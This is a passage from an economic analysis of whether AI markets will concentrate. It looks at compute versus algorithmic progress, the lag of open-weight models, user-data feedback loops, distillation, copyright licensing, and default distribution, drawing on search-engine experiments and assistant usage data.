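The convergence argument depends on all developers sharing in better algorithms. If leading developers are ahead because of methods they keep secret, their lead could last much longer. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, looked for evidence of such methods in 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They split differences in MMLU-Pro scores into the parts due to training compute, progress shared by all developers, the advantages of particular companies, and the peculiarities of individual models.

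At the frontier, compute accounted for 80 to 90 percent of performance. The best model in the last part of the period, GPT-4.5, used nearly 5,000 times as much compute as the best in the first part, Meta's Llama 2 70B. Shared progress over the same period was equivalent to only a 7.5-fold increase in compute.

Methods mattered far more below the frontier. Among major developers, the compute needed to reach a modest score fell 50-fold. Some companies got up to 61 times as much out of their compute as others did, and efficiency also varied widely between models from the same company. The study therefore found that companies do have real secrets, but that these helped more to reduce the compute small models need than to improve the best model.

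In a December 2026 post, Kaplan argues nearly the opposite, that algorithmic progress has driven most of the growth in capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. Mertens and colleagues put GPT-4.5 at about 4 × 10²⁷. If both figures are right, some newer Claude models beat GPT-4.5 with less than a fortieth of its training compute.

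Both figures are less certain than they look. The GPT-4.5 figure is an outsider's estimate, and Anthropic says outsiders have usually overestimated the compute behind its models. Mertens and colleagues got similar results when they left such estimates out. Anthropic's statement covers only "most" of its models, so the largest ones may have used more. Vladimir Nesov made this point in a forum thread, *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), and guessed that the top models, Mythos and Fable, did use more.

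Much of the disagreement comes from which models each side considers. Mertens and colleagues left out reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, because they could not measure the compute those models use while answering. With ten of them added, frontier progress appeared less dependent on training compute, though compute was still the largest factor. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best models' general capability grew almost twice as fast after April 2024 as in the two years before, and the change roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models. The Mertens study ends in March 2025, so it covers only the beginning of this faster growth.

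The two sides also count compute differently. Mertens and colleagues count the operations that went into each finished model. Kaplan agrees that this number is now a weak indicator of capability, but still calls compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because developers need large amounts of it for experiments, generated data and reinforcement learning. A training run of 10²⁶ operations would cost $1 billion at the 2021 price that Gundlach and colleagues use, and chips have become cheaper since. Anthropic spent almost $9 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, though much of that went to serving customers. A rival that could afford one training run might not be able to afford the research that made the run so efficient.

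The effects of compute and algorithms can't be fully separated, because many new methods work better in larger training runs, as Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* In his hypothetical example, one method makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10²⁰ operations and four times as efficient at 10²⁵. A developer who has the method but lacks the compute for large runs gets little from it, while one who has both can attribute the improvement to either.

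Mertens and colleagues' evidence still conflicts with Kaplan's for 2023 to early 2025, the period both cover. Mertens and colleagues have data from many companies but had to estimate some of the most important numbers, while Kaplan knows the true numbers for one company. Kaplan's evidence is better for 2026. It weakens the claim that only the largest training runs can produce the best models, but not the claim that leading developers need a great deal of compute.

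If algorithms now matter more, so does the share of them that small developers can use. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) tested six years of published methods and public training text on small models. Better text made training 12 times as efficient, and better methods made it 3.7 times as efficient. Together, that is a gain of about 1.9-fold a year, well below the 2.8-fold that Gundlach and colleagues assume. If small developers gain 1.9-fold a year while the big spender gains 2.8-fold, the gap in loss peaks at 0.30 instead of 0.20, and after ten years it is 0.17 instead of 0.09. The gap still closes, but a lead that lasts more than a decade could decide which developers survive in an industry this young.

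### How far behind open-weight models are

Open-weight models are the best test of whether followers can keep up, because anyone can measure them. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, takes each model's score on an index of general ability and finds when a public closed model first reached it. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model was China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose score Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

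The lag has no obvious trend. Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind when Meta released it in 2024, and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in early 2025. The lag also grows every day until a better open model appears. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4.

Other measures give somewhat longer lags. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the average lag at about four months on Epoch AI's general index and 4.4 months on METR's task lengths. In October 2026 Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models were six to seven months behind in cybersecurity.

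Under the convergence argument, a developer with a fixed budget would be almost a year and a half behind after three years. A lag of a few months is much shorter, but the companies behind the best open-weight models do not have fixed budgets. Some are very large, and all of them can learn from models that others have released. Their record shows that well-funded followers can stay close to the leaders, which helps customers who want an alternative supplier. It is little evidence of what a university or a small firm could train.

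The same lag can also hide a growing difference in what models can do. By Mozilla's estimate, closed models can handle tasks 1.74 times as long as open ones can. At that ratio, open models manage tasks of about 35 minutes when closed ones manage one hour, and about seven hours when closed ones manage 12. But Mozilla also finds that task length has been doubling every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both rates continued, open models would catch up in less than a year. Two short trends are a poor basis for a forecast, but they give no sign that closed models are extending their lead.

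All these comparisons use public models, but the leading developers have better unreleased ones. Raschka warns that they may have reached a given score before anyone else could see it. Anthropic's own figures, as reported by 机器之心, show that it did. In September 2026 it had an internal model that scored 181.8 on its capability index, while Fable 5.2, its best public model in December, scored 179.4. By November another internal model had reached 186.3. The true lag behind Anthropic is therefore longer than 93 days, unless the makers of open-weight models are holding back equally strong models. A developer can also use an unreleased model to gain power in ways unrelated to sales.

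Leaders can also give up some of their advantage. At the end of November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company would delay training its next frontier model by at least six weeks to work on security and alignment. If rivals did not wait, they would gain six weeks, almost half of the 93-day lag.

### Running more models, and using them for research

Developers also need compute to run a model after training it, and this could favour the largest developers more than training does. But using more compute on a single problem has diminishing returns too. Suppose a model has a 10 percent chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt, and a program can check the answers. Ten attempts give a 65 percent chance of success, 50 attempts give 99.5 percent, and another 50 add almost nothing. Fogelson and colleagues find the same tendency in published results, even for METR's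 task lengths, which have no upper limit.

A developer with more chips can also work on more problems. If it has ten times as much compute as a rival with an equally good model, it can run ten times as many copies, and the extra copies can be as useful as the first ones as long as there is other valuable work to do. Fogelson and colleagues leave this case to future research. That omission is a serious gap in the convergence argument, because releasing a model's weights gives everyone the same model but not the chips to run it on.

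A developer could use those extra copies for research on AI itself. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, from September 2026, estimates that Claude led 26 percent of the company's research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February. The estimate relies on ratings from Anthropic's own models, so an outside check would be valuable. In November, AP (2026) reported an independent monitoring group's finding that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier.

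If AI doubled the speed of one developer's algorithmic research and nobody else's, that developer's algorithms would improve by a factor of 2.8 × 2.8 = 7.8 a year, while everyone else's would improve by 2.8. In the model of Gundlach and colleagues, the gap in loss would then peak at 0.30 instead of 0.20, but after ten years it would be 0.10, hardly more than without the speedup, because loss is bounded and faster research does not move the bound. On task length, however, the leader would reach about 460 hours after five years instead of 37, while the fixed-budget developer would still be at 2.6.

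This calculation probably exaggerates the advantage, because other developers also use AI for research. If they can rent or download models only a few months older than the leader's, they should get much of the same help. The advantage lasts longer if the leader keeps its best models for its own researchers, or if its discoveries stay secret.

Anthropic, at least, thinks its secrets are worth protecting. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative because, Anthropic said, the information "could accelerate other AI developers".

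## Whether more data buys a lasting lead

A developer can keep both its data and its methods secret, and the data may be worth more. In Patel and Han's tests, better text improved training efficiency about three times as much as better methods did. But that text was public, so any developer could have used it. Data protects a developer's lead only if rivals cannot get the same data or something equally good.

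### Four kinds of training data

Data are nonrival, which means one firm can use them without leaving less for others. Two companies can both train on the same web page, but they can't run different programs on the same chip at full speed. A firm therefore has data to itself only if secrecy, a contract or the law keeps others from using them.

| Kind of data | Who can obtain it | What keeps rivals from using it |
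|---|---|---|
| Public text, such as websites and free software | Anyone able to collect and store it | Nothing, unless site owners block collection or courts forbid it |
| Licensed or proprietary collections, such as news archives | The owner and its customers | The price, or an exclusive contract |
| Records of how people use a product, such as which suggestions they accept | The company that runs the product | Secrecy |
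| Data generated by models or practice environments | Anyone with a capable model and enough computing power | Very little, though each rival must generate its own |

AI developers can generate training data for programming without users. The company Cursor makes a coding assistant that runs on its own model, Composer. Pulse 2.0's *Cursor* describes an exercise used to train Composer 2.5. The model starts with a working program and a set of tests, removes a feature, and then has to rebuild it. The tests show whether it succeeded. Cursor used 25 times as many generated tasks for this version as for Composer 2. A rival could build similar exercises from public programs, so this kind of data favours firms with computing power more than firms with many users.

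### When the feedback loop protects a leader

A company can use data about what works for its users to improve its product, which attracts more users, who produce more data. Some supporters of early antitrust action, including the US Federal Trade Commission, worry that firms with large stores of data could gain an unassailable lead in generative AI. *Is Data Really A Barrier to Entry?* (2026) disputes that theory.

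In *Is knowledge power?*, Hagiu and Wright explain why learning from user data often gives a company little protection from competitors. One condition for lasting protection is that the product keeps improving even when it already has many users. A smart thermostat doesn't meet this condition because it learns a household's preferences quickly, so a new brand soon works as well as an old one. A self-driving car is more likely to meet it, because the car must handle rare events such as dust storms, and a small gain in accuracy can decide whether it is safe to sell.

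What the company learns from one user must also help others. A thermostat's record of one family's habits gives that family a reason to keep the thermostat, but does nothing for a new customer. The leader's advantage is strongest when each user's data improves the product both for that user and for others.

Even then, rivals may find a substitute for the data. Speech-recognition programs once had to learn each user's voice, which favoured established products such as Dragon. Public datasets and better algorithms later let many companies build programs that could recognise new users' voices without that training. By 2021 the value of customer data in speech recognition had largely disappeared, according to Oxera's *Data enabled learning policy implications* (2021). Ordinary network effects tend to last longer, because each new telephone subscriber gives the others one more person to call,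 even when the network already has millions.

Hovenkamp points out that a company with several products can sometimes use data from one to improve another. But the data have to fit the task. When the start-up x.ai built an assistant that arranged meetings by email, its founder said that Google had no useful data for the job. Google had plenty of calendars and emails, but no records of people negotiating with an AI agent.

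A small example shows how much protection the loop might give. Suppose a product's quality depends on its users as follows:

quality = 50 + 2 × log₂(millions of users)

A newcomer with 1 million users scores 50. A leader with 64 million scores 62, because going from 1 to 64 takes six doublings and each adds 2 points. If both companies double their users, each gains 2 points and the gap stays at 12. But the newcomer needs only 1 million more users to gain those 2 points, while the leader needs 64 million more.

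Now suppose that a 2-point improvement attracts 10 percent more users. Those users add 2 × log₂(1.1) = 0.28 points, which attract just over 1 percent more users. The gains keep shrinking with each round and total about 0.3 points. The leader would take over the market only if the improvement from one doubling of users attracted enough people to double the number of users again.

### What search engines gain from more users

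The best measurements come from web search, where clicks indicate whether people found what they wanted. In *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026) followed 43,991 queries that were new to Microsoft's search engine, Bing. They estimated that the share of people who clicked on the top result for a query rose almost exactly with the logarithm of the number of searches for that query. Going from 1 search to 5,000 added 6.1 percentage points, or about half a point per doubling.

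By this estimate, access to all of Google's data would raise Bing's overall rate from 23.5 to 24.8 percent. In a simulation of the American desktop market, sharing the data left Google's market share unchanged at 88.9 percent. Quality also seemed to have little effect on which search engine people used. The researchers paid some Google users to try Bing and secretly reversed the order of its results for some of them. Bing's share fell an estimated 3.4 points more among those users, a difference not statistically distinguishable from zero, though the true effect could have been as large as 9 points. If both effects are this weak, the feedback loop cannot explain much of Google's lead, and default settings and habit probably explain more. Allcott and colleagues call their estimate of the value of data speculative, partly because it relies on new queries.

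A much smaller search engine had more to gain from extra data. Klein, Kurmangaliyeva and colleagues (2025), in *How Important Are User-Generated Data for Search Result Quality?*, worked with Cliqz, a German company. Cliqz kept its algorithm fixed and varied the share of its user data that the algorithm could use from 0.1 to 100 percent. People then rated a sample of the results without knowing which search engine had produced them. For popular queries, quality stopped improving at about 20 percent of the data, and Cliqz did about as well as Google. Rare queries, each typed about once a week, made up 74 percent of searches. For these, quality was still rising at 100 percent of the data, and Cliqz was far behind Google.

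The difference in size can explain much of the apparent conflict between the two findings. Google has about eight times Bing's share of American desktop search, which puts Bing three doublings behind. A search engine with a thousandth of Google's data is about ten doublings behind, so sharing the data would help it much more than it would help Bing. Klein and colleagues think such sharing is necessary for more competition but probably not enough. Shortly after the experiment, Cliqz announced that it was closing.

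A small company can also use the leader's results without seeing its data. *Trade-Offs in Leveraging External Data Capabilities* (Lei, Chen and Sen, 2026) studied a Chinese app that completed users' search queries partly with suggestions from the country's leading search engine. The company randomly split 2.3 million users into two groups and withheld the leader's suggestions from one for 108 days. This reduced clicks on suggestions by 4.6 percent on average. The loss was 8 or 9 percent in the first three weeks but only about 4 percent by the end, apparently because the app had gathered more data of its own. Relying on the leader had improved the product immediately but slowed the company's own learning.

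### Thin evidence from AI assistants

There is much less evidence on AI assistants. Companies have published tests of models retrained on user data, but unlike the Cliqz experiment, these tests do not compare a large amount of data with a small one. They show that user data can help, but not how far behind a competitor with less data would be.

Meta's *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account. It describes how the company repeatedly retrained the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. In week-long randomised tests, seven of eight new versions increased engagement, and the best raised activity per active user by 19.4 percent, though higher engagement doesn't mean that the characters became more useful. But the main training signal came from paid annotators, because users' behaviour was too noisy, and a rival with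 enough money could hire annotators too.

Meta's data lost value quickly. Training on conversations with the latest version produced 10.6 percent more activity per active user than training on conversations with earlier versions. Facts also go out of date. *Agent-in-the-Loop* (2025), a study of customer-support software, cites a test in which models without updates lost more than 20 percentage points of accuracy on news questions within a few years. Old data is therefore a weak barrier to entry, but a steady supply of new data could be a stronger one.

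Coding agents are a promising case for the feedback loop because programmers quickly keep or discard what the agent writes. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that Cursor can use these reactions to release a new version of Composer as often as every five hours. In one test, the retrained model's edits were 2.28 percent more likely to stay in the program, and users sent 3.13 percent fewer dissatisfied replies. These gains are useful but small, and Cursor still does most of its training in simulated environments.

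The method improved Cursor's autocomplete tool more. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jai report that a new model made 21 percent fewer suggestions and that users accepted them at a 28 percent higher rate. Since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01, programmers would have accepted roughly as many suggestions as before while seeing fewer bad ones.

User data may also help newcomers. According to Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Cursor specialised an open-source model for the way its customers worked instead of training one from scratch. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a theoretical model to suggest that this kind of experience makes it easier for a supplier to keep a business customer if it is useful only with that supplier's model, and harder if it carries over to other models.

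Better models may have less to learn from their users. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) gave models real users' complaints and asked them to correct their answers. The complaints raised a small model's success rate from 26 to 53 percent and a larger model's from 70 to 89 percent. Only about 48 percent of the complaints applied to everyone who might ask the same question. For example, a user who asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan has not found a mistake that the developer should correct for everyone. The experiment did not retrain the models, so it is only indirect evidence about the feedback loop.

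### Distillation as a leak

Distillation lets a developer copy some of what a competitor's model has learned without access to the competitor's data. The developer sends many questions to the competitor's model, collects the answers, usually removes the bad ones, and trains its own model to produce similar answers. A million answers of 2,000 tokens each would cost $20,000 at the $10 per million output tokens that OpenAI charged for GPT-4o in late 2024.

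Hagiu and Wright say that data give a lasting advantage only if rivals cannot copy the resulting improvements. Their example is a call centre that uses customers' feedback to assign difficult calls to experienced staff, a practice competitors cannot see. An AI model's answers are much easier to copy, because any customer can collect them. If a developer has used millions of complaints to make its model explain medical results clearly, a student model can learn the clearer style from those answers without needing the complaints.

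Mertens and colleagues list teacher models among the possible sources of a company's advantage. Microsoft had the 61-fold efficiency advantage they found. It trained its small Phi models partly on text written by OpenAI's models, which may explain some of that advantage.

Distillation does not remove the whole advantage. The student model learns only from the questions its developer thinks to ask, and the developer never sees how the teacher's users react. The teacher's owner can hide the model's reasoning, block suspicious accounts or keep its best model unreleased. A company that relies on distillation may also put less effort into collecting its own data, as the Chinese app did with search suggestions.

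Distillation became a political dispute in 2026, when American developers accused Chinese competitors of collecting their models' answers in bulk and breaking the terms of service. The July open letter and Anthropic's call for a crackdown were part of this dispute. Any rule would be difficult to enforce, because a distillation request can look exactly like an ordinary customer's. Strict enforcement would help leaders keep what they learn from users, but it could also deprive small developers of a cheap source of training data.

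### Copyright and the price of permission

Copyright law affects how much public text remains free to use. In June 2025, two federal judges in California reached different conclusions about training on books. One ruled that Anthropic could lawfully train on books it had bought, but not keep a library of pirated copies. The other ruled for Meta, but suggested that training without permission would often be illegal if the model's output damaged the market for the original works. Neither decision binds other courts.

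These approaches would affect competition very differently. If buying one copy is enough, a million books at $20 each cost $20 million, a small part of a frontier developer's budget. If every author can demand a licence, the cost could be much higher, and a developer would also have to find the owners and negotiate with them. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the claims over pirated books. That is about what it spent on computing and infrastructure in an average month in the first half of 2026, but it would bankrupt most start-ups.

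A fixed-price licence favours large developers, just as a fixed training cost does. A fee based on sales would avoid this, since large and small developers would pay the same amount per unit. An exclusive licence is worse for newcomers than an expensive one, because they cannot buy the archive at any price. The OECD lists exclusive data partnerships among the main risks to competition in AI.

Large developers may also be able to offer publishers something other than money. *Data Sharing with a Generative AI Competitor* (2025) models a publisher and an AI platform that both want to attract users. Under some conditions, the publisher is willing to pay the platform to take its data. If real publishers behaved this way, a platform with a large audience could get data cheaply, while a newcomer would have to pay for it.

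Timing also favours established developers. Many of them collected text from news sites before publishers started blocking web crawlers. A newcomer now has to buy that text, find a substitute or do without it, while the older companies may still have their copies.

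## Whether control of distribution keeps users in place

A developer with an average model and ordinary data could still keep its users if it controls how they reach AI. Most people, for example, use the search engine that came with their phone. If they treat AI assistants the same way, the companies that own phones, browsers and office software have an advantage that rivals cannot overcome just by training better models.

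### How an average model could win

Apple has no leading AI model, but it chooses the default assistant on every iPhone, the one the phone uses unless its owner picks another. In January 2026 it arranged for Google's Gemini models to power a new version of that assistant, Siri. Siri's users will still be Apple's customers, and Apple could later switch suppliers without asking them.

Bundling, or selling several products together for one price, can also keep customers from buying a better product. Suppose an office suite includes an assistant worth $12 a month per worker, and a rival charges $10 for one worth $20. An employer that already pays for the suite would gain only $8 by switching to the rival's assistant, which is less than its price, so the employer doesn't buy it. If the suite's owner sold its assistant separately for $10, the employer would choose the rival's, which would leave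 it $10 better off instead of $2. Microsoft used bundling against Netscape in the 1990s by including its own browser in Windows at no extra charge.

The company that controls a phone's operating system can let its own assistant read messages, open other apps and respond to the side button, while refusing rivals the same access. It can also charge a commission on subscriptions bought inside a rival's app. If the commission is 30 percent, the rival keeps $14 of a $20 subscription, while the operating system's owner keeps all $20 of its own.

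Stored personal history is different because any assistant can collect it. After a year of conversations, an assistant may have a record of a user's job, family and tastes, and an equally good model without that history will give worse answers. If a new assistant gathers the same information in a week, the user loses little by switching, as with the smart thermostat, but years of notes on a complicated project would be harder to replace.

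Agents that act for a user could extend the power of defaults to other markets. A person who asks an assistant to book a hotel may never see the hotels it rejected, so the assistant's owner could favour hotels that pay it. In *State of AI 2026*, a report for the data company Sensor Tower, Huang (2026) finds that AI services now send more than 1.5 percent of visits to the websites of Walmart and Target, which have linked their shops to AI assistants. Amazon's share is lower because it limits those services' access to its site. Users of Amazon's own shopping assistant, Rufus, buy at nearly twice the rate of other visitors, though they may already have been more likely to buy.

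### What experiments on search engines separate

Web search is the best evidence on whether defaults stop people from switching. Google has about 90 percent of the world market and spends about $26 billion a year to be the default search engine in browsers and on phones. In 2024 a US court ruled that Google had maintained its monopoly illegally. Google argued that people use its search engine because it is better.

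Allcott and colleagues tested both explanations in the same experiment that measured how much search quality matters to users. They recruited 2,354 people who searched on desktop computers, 96 percent of whom mainly used Google, and randomly assigned them to several groups.

People in one group had to choose a search engine and got step-by-step help setting it up. This removed nearly all the effort of switching, yet only 1.2 percent of Google users moved to Bing, so effort alone explains very little of Google's lead.

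The researchers offered a second group money, usually $10, to use Bing for two weeks and then choose again. Among Google users, 58 percent accepted, and a third of those kept Bing after the payments stopped. That is about 19 percent of those offered the money, compared with 1.2 percent of the people who chose without trying Bing first. Two-thirds of those who kept Bing said it was better than they had expected. Many people had evidently preferred Google because they did not know how good Bing was.

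A third group was offered $10 to make Bing their default for two days and got no reminder afterward. Of the 81 percent who accepted, 46 percent were still using Bing two months later. When these users were asked why, 38 percent said they preferred Bing and 42 percent said they had forgotten to change back or were too lazy to. The second answer is direct evidence of inattention, which would have kept the people who gave it with almost any adequate default.

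Real preference still accounts for most of Google's share. Offering Google users $1 to use Bing for two weeks raised Bing's share among them to 31 percent, but offering $25 raised it only to 74 percent, so about a quarter turned down the larger offer. Allcott and colleagues estimate that if nobody faced switching costs, forgot to switch or misjudged quality, Bing's share of the American desktop market would rise from 11 to 24 percent, and Google would keep about three-quarters.

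The participants were paid survey takers with more education and income than the average American. Switching may also be harder on phones. And because a search engine can work with little information about the user, the experiment cannot show how strongly an assistant's memory would keep people from switching.

### What the court changed

In September 2025 Judge Amit Mehta, who had ruled against Google, refused to make the company sell its Chrome browser. But he prohibited exclusive contracts for distributing Google's search engine, Chrome, Google Assistant and the Gemini app, so a phone maker that installs Gemini can install a competitor too. Mehta included AI products because he did not want Google to win the AI market with the contracts that had protected its search engine. Google may still pay for default placement, including for Gemini, but in December 2025 Mehta limited default contracts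 to one year.

The court also ordered Google to share some search data with qualified competitors, but it did not require screens that ask people to choose a search engine. The experiment suggests that neither measure would raise Bing's market share much. Allcott and colleagues estimate that a choice screen shown when people install Chrome would add 1.3 percentage points. Making Bing the default in every browser would add 39 points, but it would cost the average consumer the equivalent of $73 a year, because many people would stay with a search engine they liked less.

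In the simulation, a combined approach did better. Browsers would start with Bing and show the choice screen only after some time, so people would choose after trying both Google and Bing. Google's share would fall by 15 percentage points, with almost no harm to consumers.

Both sides have appealed. MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026) reports that enforcers want the appeals court to overturn the decision that lets Google share advertising revenue with Apple and others. The states in the case argue that Google would otherwise be "free to buy tomorrow's defaults" with its illegal gains, according to Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*. Google wants the whole verdict reversed, arguing that competing on merit is never illegal. The Justice Department and Google jointly asked the court to hear arguments as soon as December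 9, 2026.

Sandeep Vaheesan of the Open Markets Institute, which filed briefs supporting the government, thinks the remedies are far too weak. In *The Google Remedies Turn Landmark Verdicts Into a Whimper*, Vaheesan (2026) complains that two judges have found that Google broke the law, in search and in advertising, but neither has broken up the company. Vaheesan accepts, though, that Google first won the search market with a superior product, which fits the finding that many people do prefer it.

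### Who uses which assistant

AI assistants offer a test of these ideas in a younger market. In late September 2026, OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly ChatGPT users, according to The News in Data's *ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users in under four years*. Google announced in August that Gemini had passed a billion monthly users. These counts are hard to compare because someone who opens an app once a month is a monthly user but usually not a weekly one.

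Each independent estimate applies one method to every assistant, but the estimates differ on the size of ChatGPT's lead. Sensor Tower counts users. The audience-measurement firm Comscore counts the prompts that Americans type, and *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026) gives Comscore's figures for seven assistants. The marketing firm Graphite counts visits to websites and apps (EconoTimes, *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions*, 2026).

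| Measure | Date | ChatGPT | Gemini | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly users (Sensor Tower) | May 2026 | 1.1 billion | 662 million | 245 million |
| Share of users (Sensor Tower) | May 2026 | 46.4% | 27.7% | 10.3% |
| Share of US prompts (Comscore) | June 2026 | 50% | 30% | not given |
| Share of sessions on six services (Graphite) | September 2026 | over 81% | under 10% | under 10% |
| Minutes per user per month (Sensor Tower) | first half of 2026 | 215 | 100 | 120 |

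Differences in how much people use each assistant explain part of the disagreement. ChatGPT has 55 percent of the three assistants' combined users in the table, but about 71 percent of the total time when each assistant's users are multiplied by their average minutes. Gemini may also do worse in Graphite's count if some people use it through other Google products.

ChatGPT, the early leader, is losing share by most of these measures. According to Digital Applied (2026), its share of users fell from 65.3 percent in December 2024 to 52.8 percent a year later and 46.4 percent in May 2026. In Comscore's data, its share of American prompts fell from 70 to 50 percent in the first half of 2026, while Gemini's rose from 17 to 30 percent, but Comscore did not publish its sample sizes. The number of people using ChatGPT still kept growing.

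An assistant's share can fall even if none of its users leave. Suppose 100 people use ChatGPT and 50 of them also start using Gemini. If each assistant's share is its users divided by the sum of every assistant's users, ChatGPT's share drops from 100 to 67 percent, though it has lost no one. Using several competing services is called multi-homing, and Keys (2026), in *Comscore*, attributes ChatGPT's lower share of prompts to people trying rivals and adding them to their routines. User and session counts cannot show how many people do this.

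Distribution has helped some of ChatGPT's rivals. Huang credits much of Gemini's growth to its place in Android and Google's other services. Meta AI, which comes with WhatsApp and Instagram, reached a billion monthly users in 20 months, while ChatGPT took about 44 months to reach a billion weekly users. But Grok had only 117 million monthly users in March 2026, even though it comes with the social network X. By one estimate, Claude's mobile app grew from 9 million to 157 million users in the year to August 2026, although Anthropic owns no phone operating system, browser or social network of comparable reach.

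Some people leave when they have a reason to. In March 2026, after OpenAI made an agreement with the US Department of War and Anthropic declined one, people deleted the ChatGPT app at about three times the usual rate for a week. Claude had more daily downloads than ChatGPT from March 1 to 5, but ChatGPT then regained the lead. Surveys by Epoch AI and Ipsos in March and April found that the share of American adults who used Claude each week rose from 3.0 to 4.3 percent. No other assistant had a statistically significant increase, and Claude's was barely significant. The episode shows that users who follow the news can change assistants in minutes, but it provides little evidence about those who don't.

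### Businesses that pay by the token

A business can also buy access to a model through a programming interface, which lets its software send text to the model and receive an answer. The business pays for each token, so it can save money by switching to a cheaper model, whereas someone with a free chat account saves nothing by leaving. The business's customers may not know which model it uses. If two suppliers accept requests in a similar format, switching can take a few lines of code and some tests to check that the answers are still good enough.

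These buyers try new models quickly. Fradkin (2025), in *Demand for LLMs*, studied OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can reach many companies' models. Use of a new model rose rapidly after release and settled within weeks, and many apps used several models at once. Some new models took customers from competitors, while others mostly attracted new demand. Fradkin concludes that models differ enough for suppliers to keep some power over prices. But OpenRouter's customers have chosen a service that makes switching easy, so they probably switch more than the average business.

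Some buyers switch to cheaper models, but others don't. Du (2026) estimates in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* that OpenAI's market share fell from 65 to 34 percent over about three years, while the Chinese developer DeepSeek went from nothing to 13 percent in 18 months. DeepSeek's R1 reasoning model cost $0.55 per million input tokens when OpenAI's o1 cost $15. Yet in the following quarter, the price Du reports for reasoning models was back at $10. The price of the cheapest tier of models has halved about every 13 months, but the price of the most expensive tier shows no steady decline, which suggests that some customers will pay a great deal for abilities they can't get elsewhere.

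Buyers care about speed too, including when they choose among companies that host the same open-weight model. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) found that 77.1 percent of default routing settings in its sample favoured performance over the lowest price. This is a share of settings, not requests, and the share of requests could differ if a few heavy users behave differently.

Switching becomes harder as a business connects a model to more of its own systems. Suppose a company spends $50,000 a month on a model and could get the same work from a competitor for 40 percent less. If rewriting and testing its software costs $30,000, the company recovers that in six weeks by saving $20,000 a month. If it has agents that work with its payroll, files and customer records, moving them might cost $300,000, which would take 15 months to recover. The OECD found that a model usually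 remains the best at its price for only a few months, so the current supplier may match the offer long before then, and the company would be sensible to stay.

### An open market or an early phase

The leading assistant's share fell 19 points in 17 months, and software developers adopt new models within weeks. This could mean that AI is an open market, or that it is still in the early phase of Wu's Cycle, when customers have little to lose by leaving. In support of the second reading, many people have not yet built up a long history with an assistant or let one spend their money, and many companies are still connecting their systems to AI.

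On October 9, 2026, Google removed two of the three models available to free Gemini users, leaving only Flash-Lite. Their response could help show whether control of distribution keeps users in place. If defaults do not matter much, these users should leave about as readily on Android phones, where Google controls the system, as on iPhones. If they leave less readily on Android, Google's control of distribution is probably keeping them, although people who choose Android may like Google more to begin with.

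Researchers could test the effect of memory by studying what happens when an assistant makes it easier to export a user's history. If people stay to avoid losing their history, departures should rise more among long-standing users than among new ones. Just comparing how often the two groups leave is not enough, because people who have used an assistant for years may stay because they like it.

A supplier that knows its customers cannot easily leave has an incentive to offer newcomers a discount and charge existing customers more. A widening gap between the two prices for the same model would be a sign of lock-in, and so would new models taking months instead of weeks to win business from old ones. For agents, the equivalent sign would be users staying with an assistant that keeps choosing sellers who pay the company that owns it, even when the users could get a better deal elsewhere.

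### Portability and interoperability

Portability rules let people take their data to a competitor. Interoperability rules require a company to let competitors' products work with its own. The European Union's Digital Markets Act already imposes both on the largest platforms, for services such as phone operating systems.

Portability would let users keep their personal history when they switch assistants. People can already ask one assistant to summarise what it knows about them and paste the answer into another, but a summary leaves out much of the detail and the user's connected accounts and permissions. A standard file that any assistant could read would work better. The effect may be modest, since removing the effort of switching moved only 1.2 percent of Google users in the search experiment. The benefit should be larger for assistants if their memories become valuable, and companies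 would probably find it easier to agree on a common format before each has years of records in its own.

Interoperability would deal more directly with the power of phone and software companies. It could let an independent assistant open when the user presses a phone's side button, read the user's calendar, or work inside an office suite as fully as the suite's own assistant does. That would help a company that has a good model but no devices. It would not change which assistant comes with the phone, so inattentive users would keep using that one.

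These rules also carry a security risk, because a phone that lets every assistant read its messages also lets in fraudulent ones. Apple and Google would need some right to refuse access, and they could use it to keep out honest competitors. A regulator would then have to judge the refusals one by one, which can take a long time. In October 2026, more than a year after the Google ruling, Google was still telling the trial court that enforcers wanted measures beyond what the court had ordered, as Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes* reported.

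Neither kind of rule gives people experience with an alternative, which mattered most in the search experiment. A phone maker could start new owners with one assistant, give them a free trial of another, and ask them to choose after a month. This should have less effect on people who have already tried several assistants than trying Bing had on Google users who had never used it. A month is long enough for the first assistant to collect a good deal of information about its user, so the trial would be fair only if the user could transfer that information to the second.

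## How concentrated the AI supply chain is now

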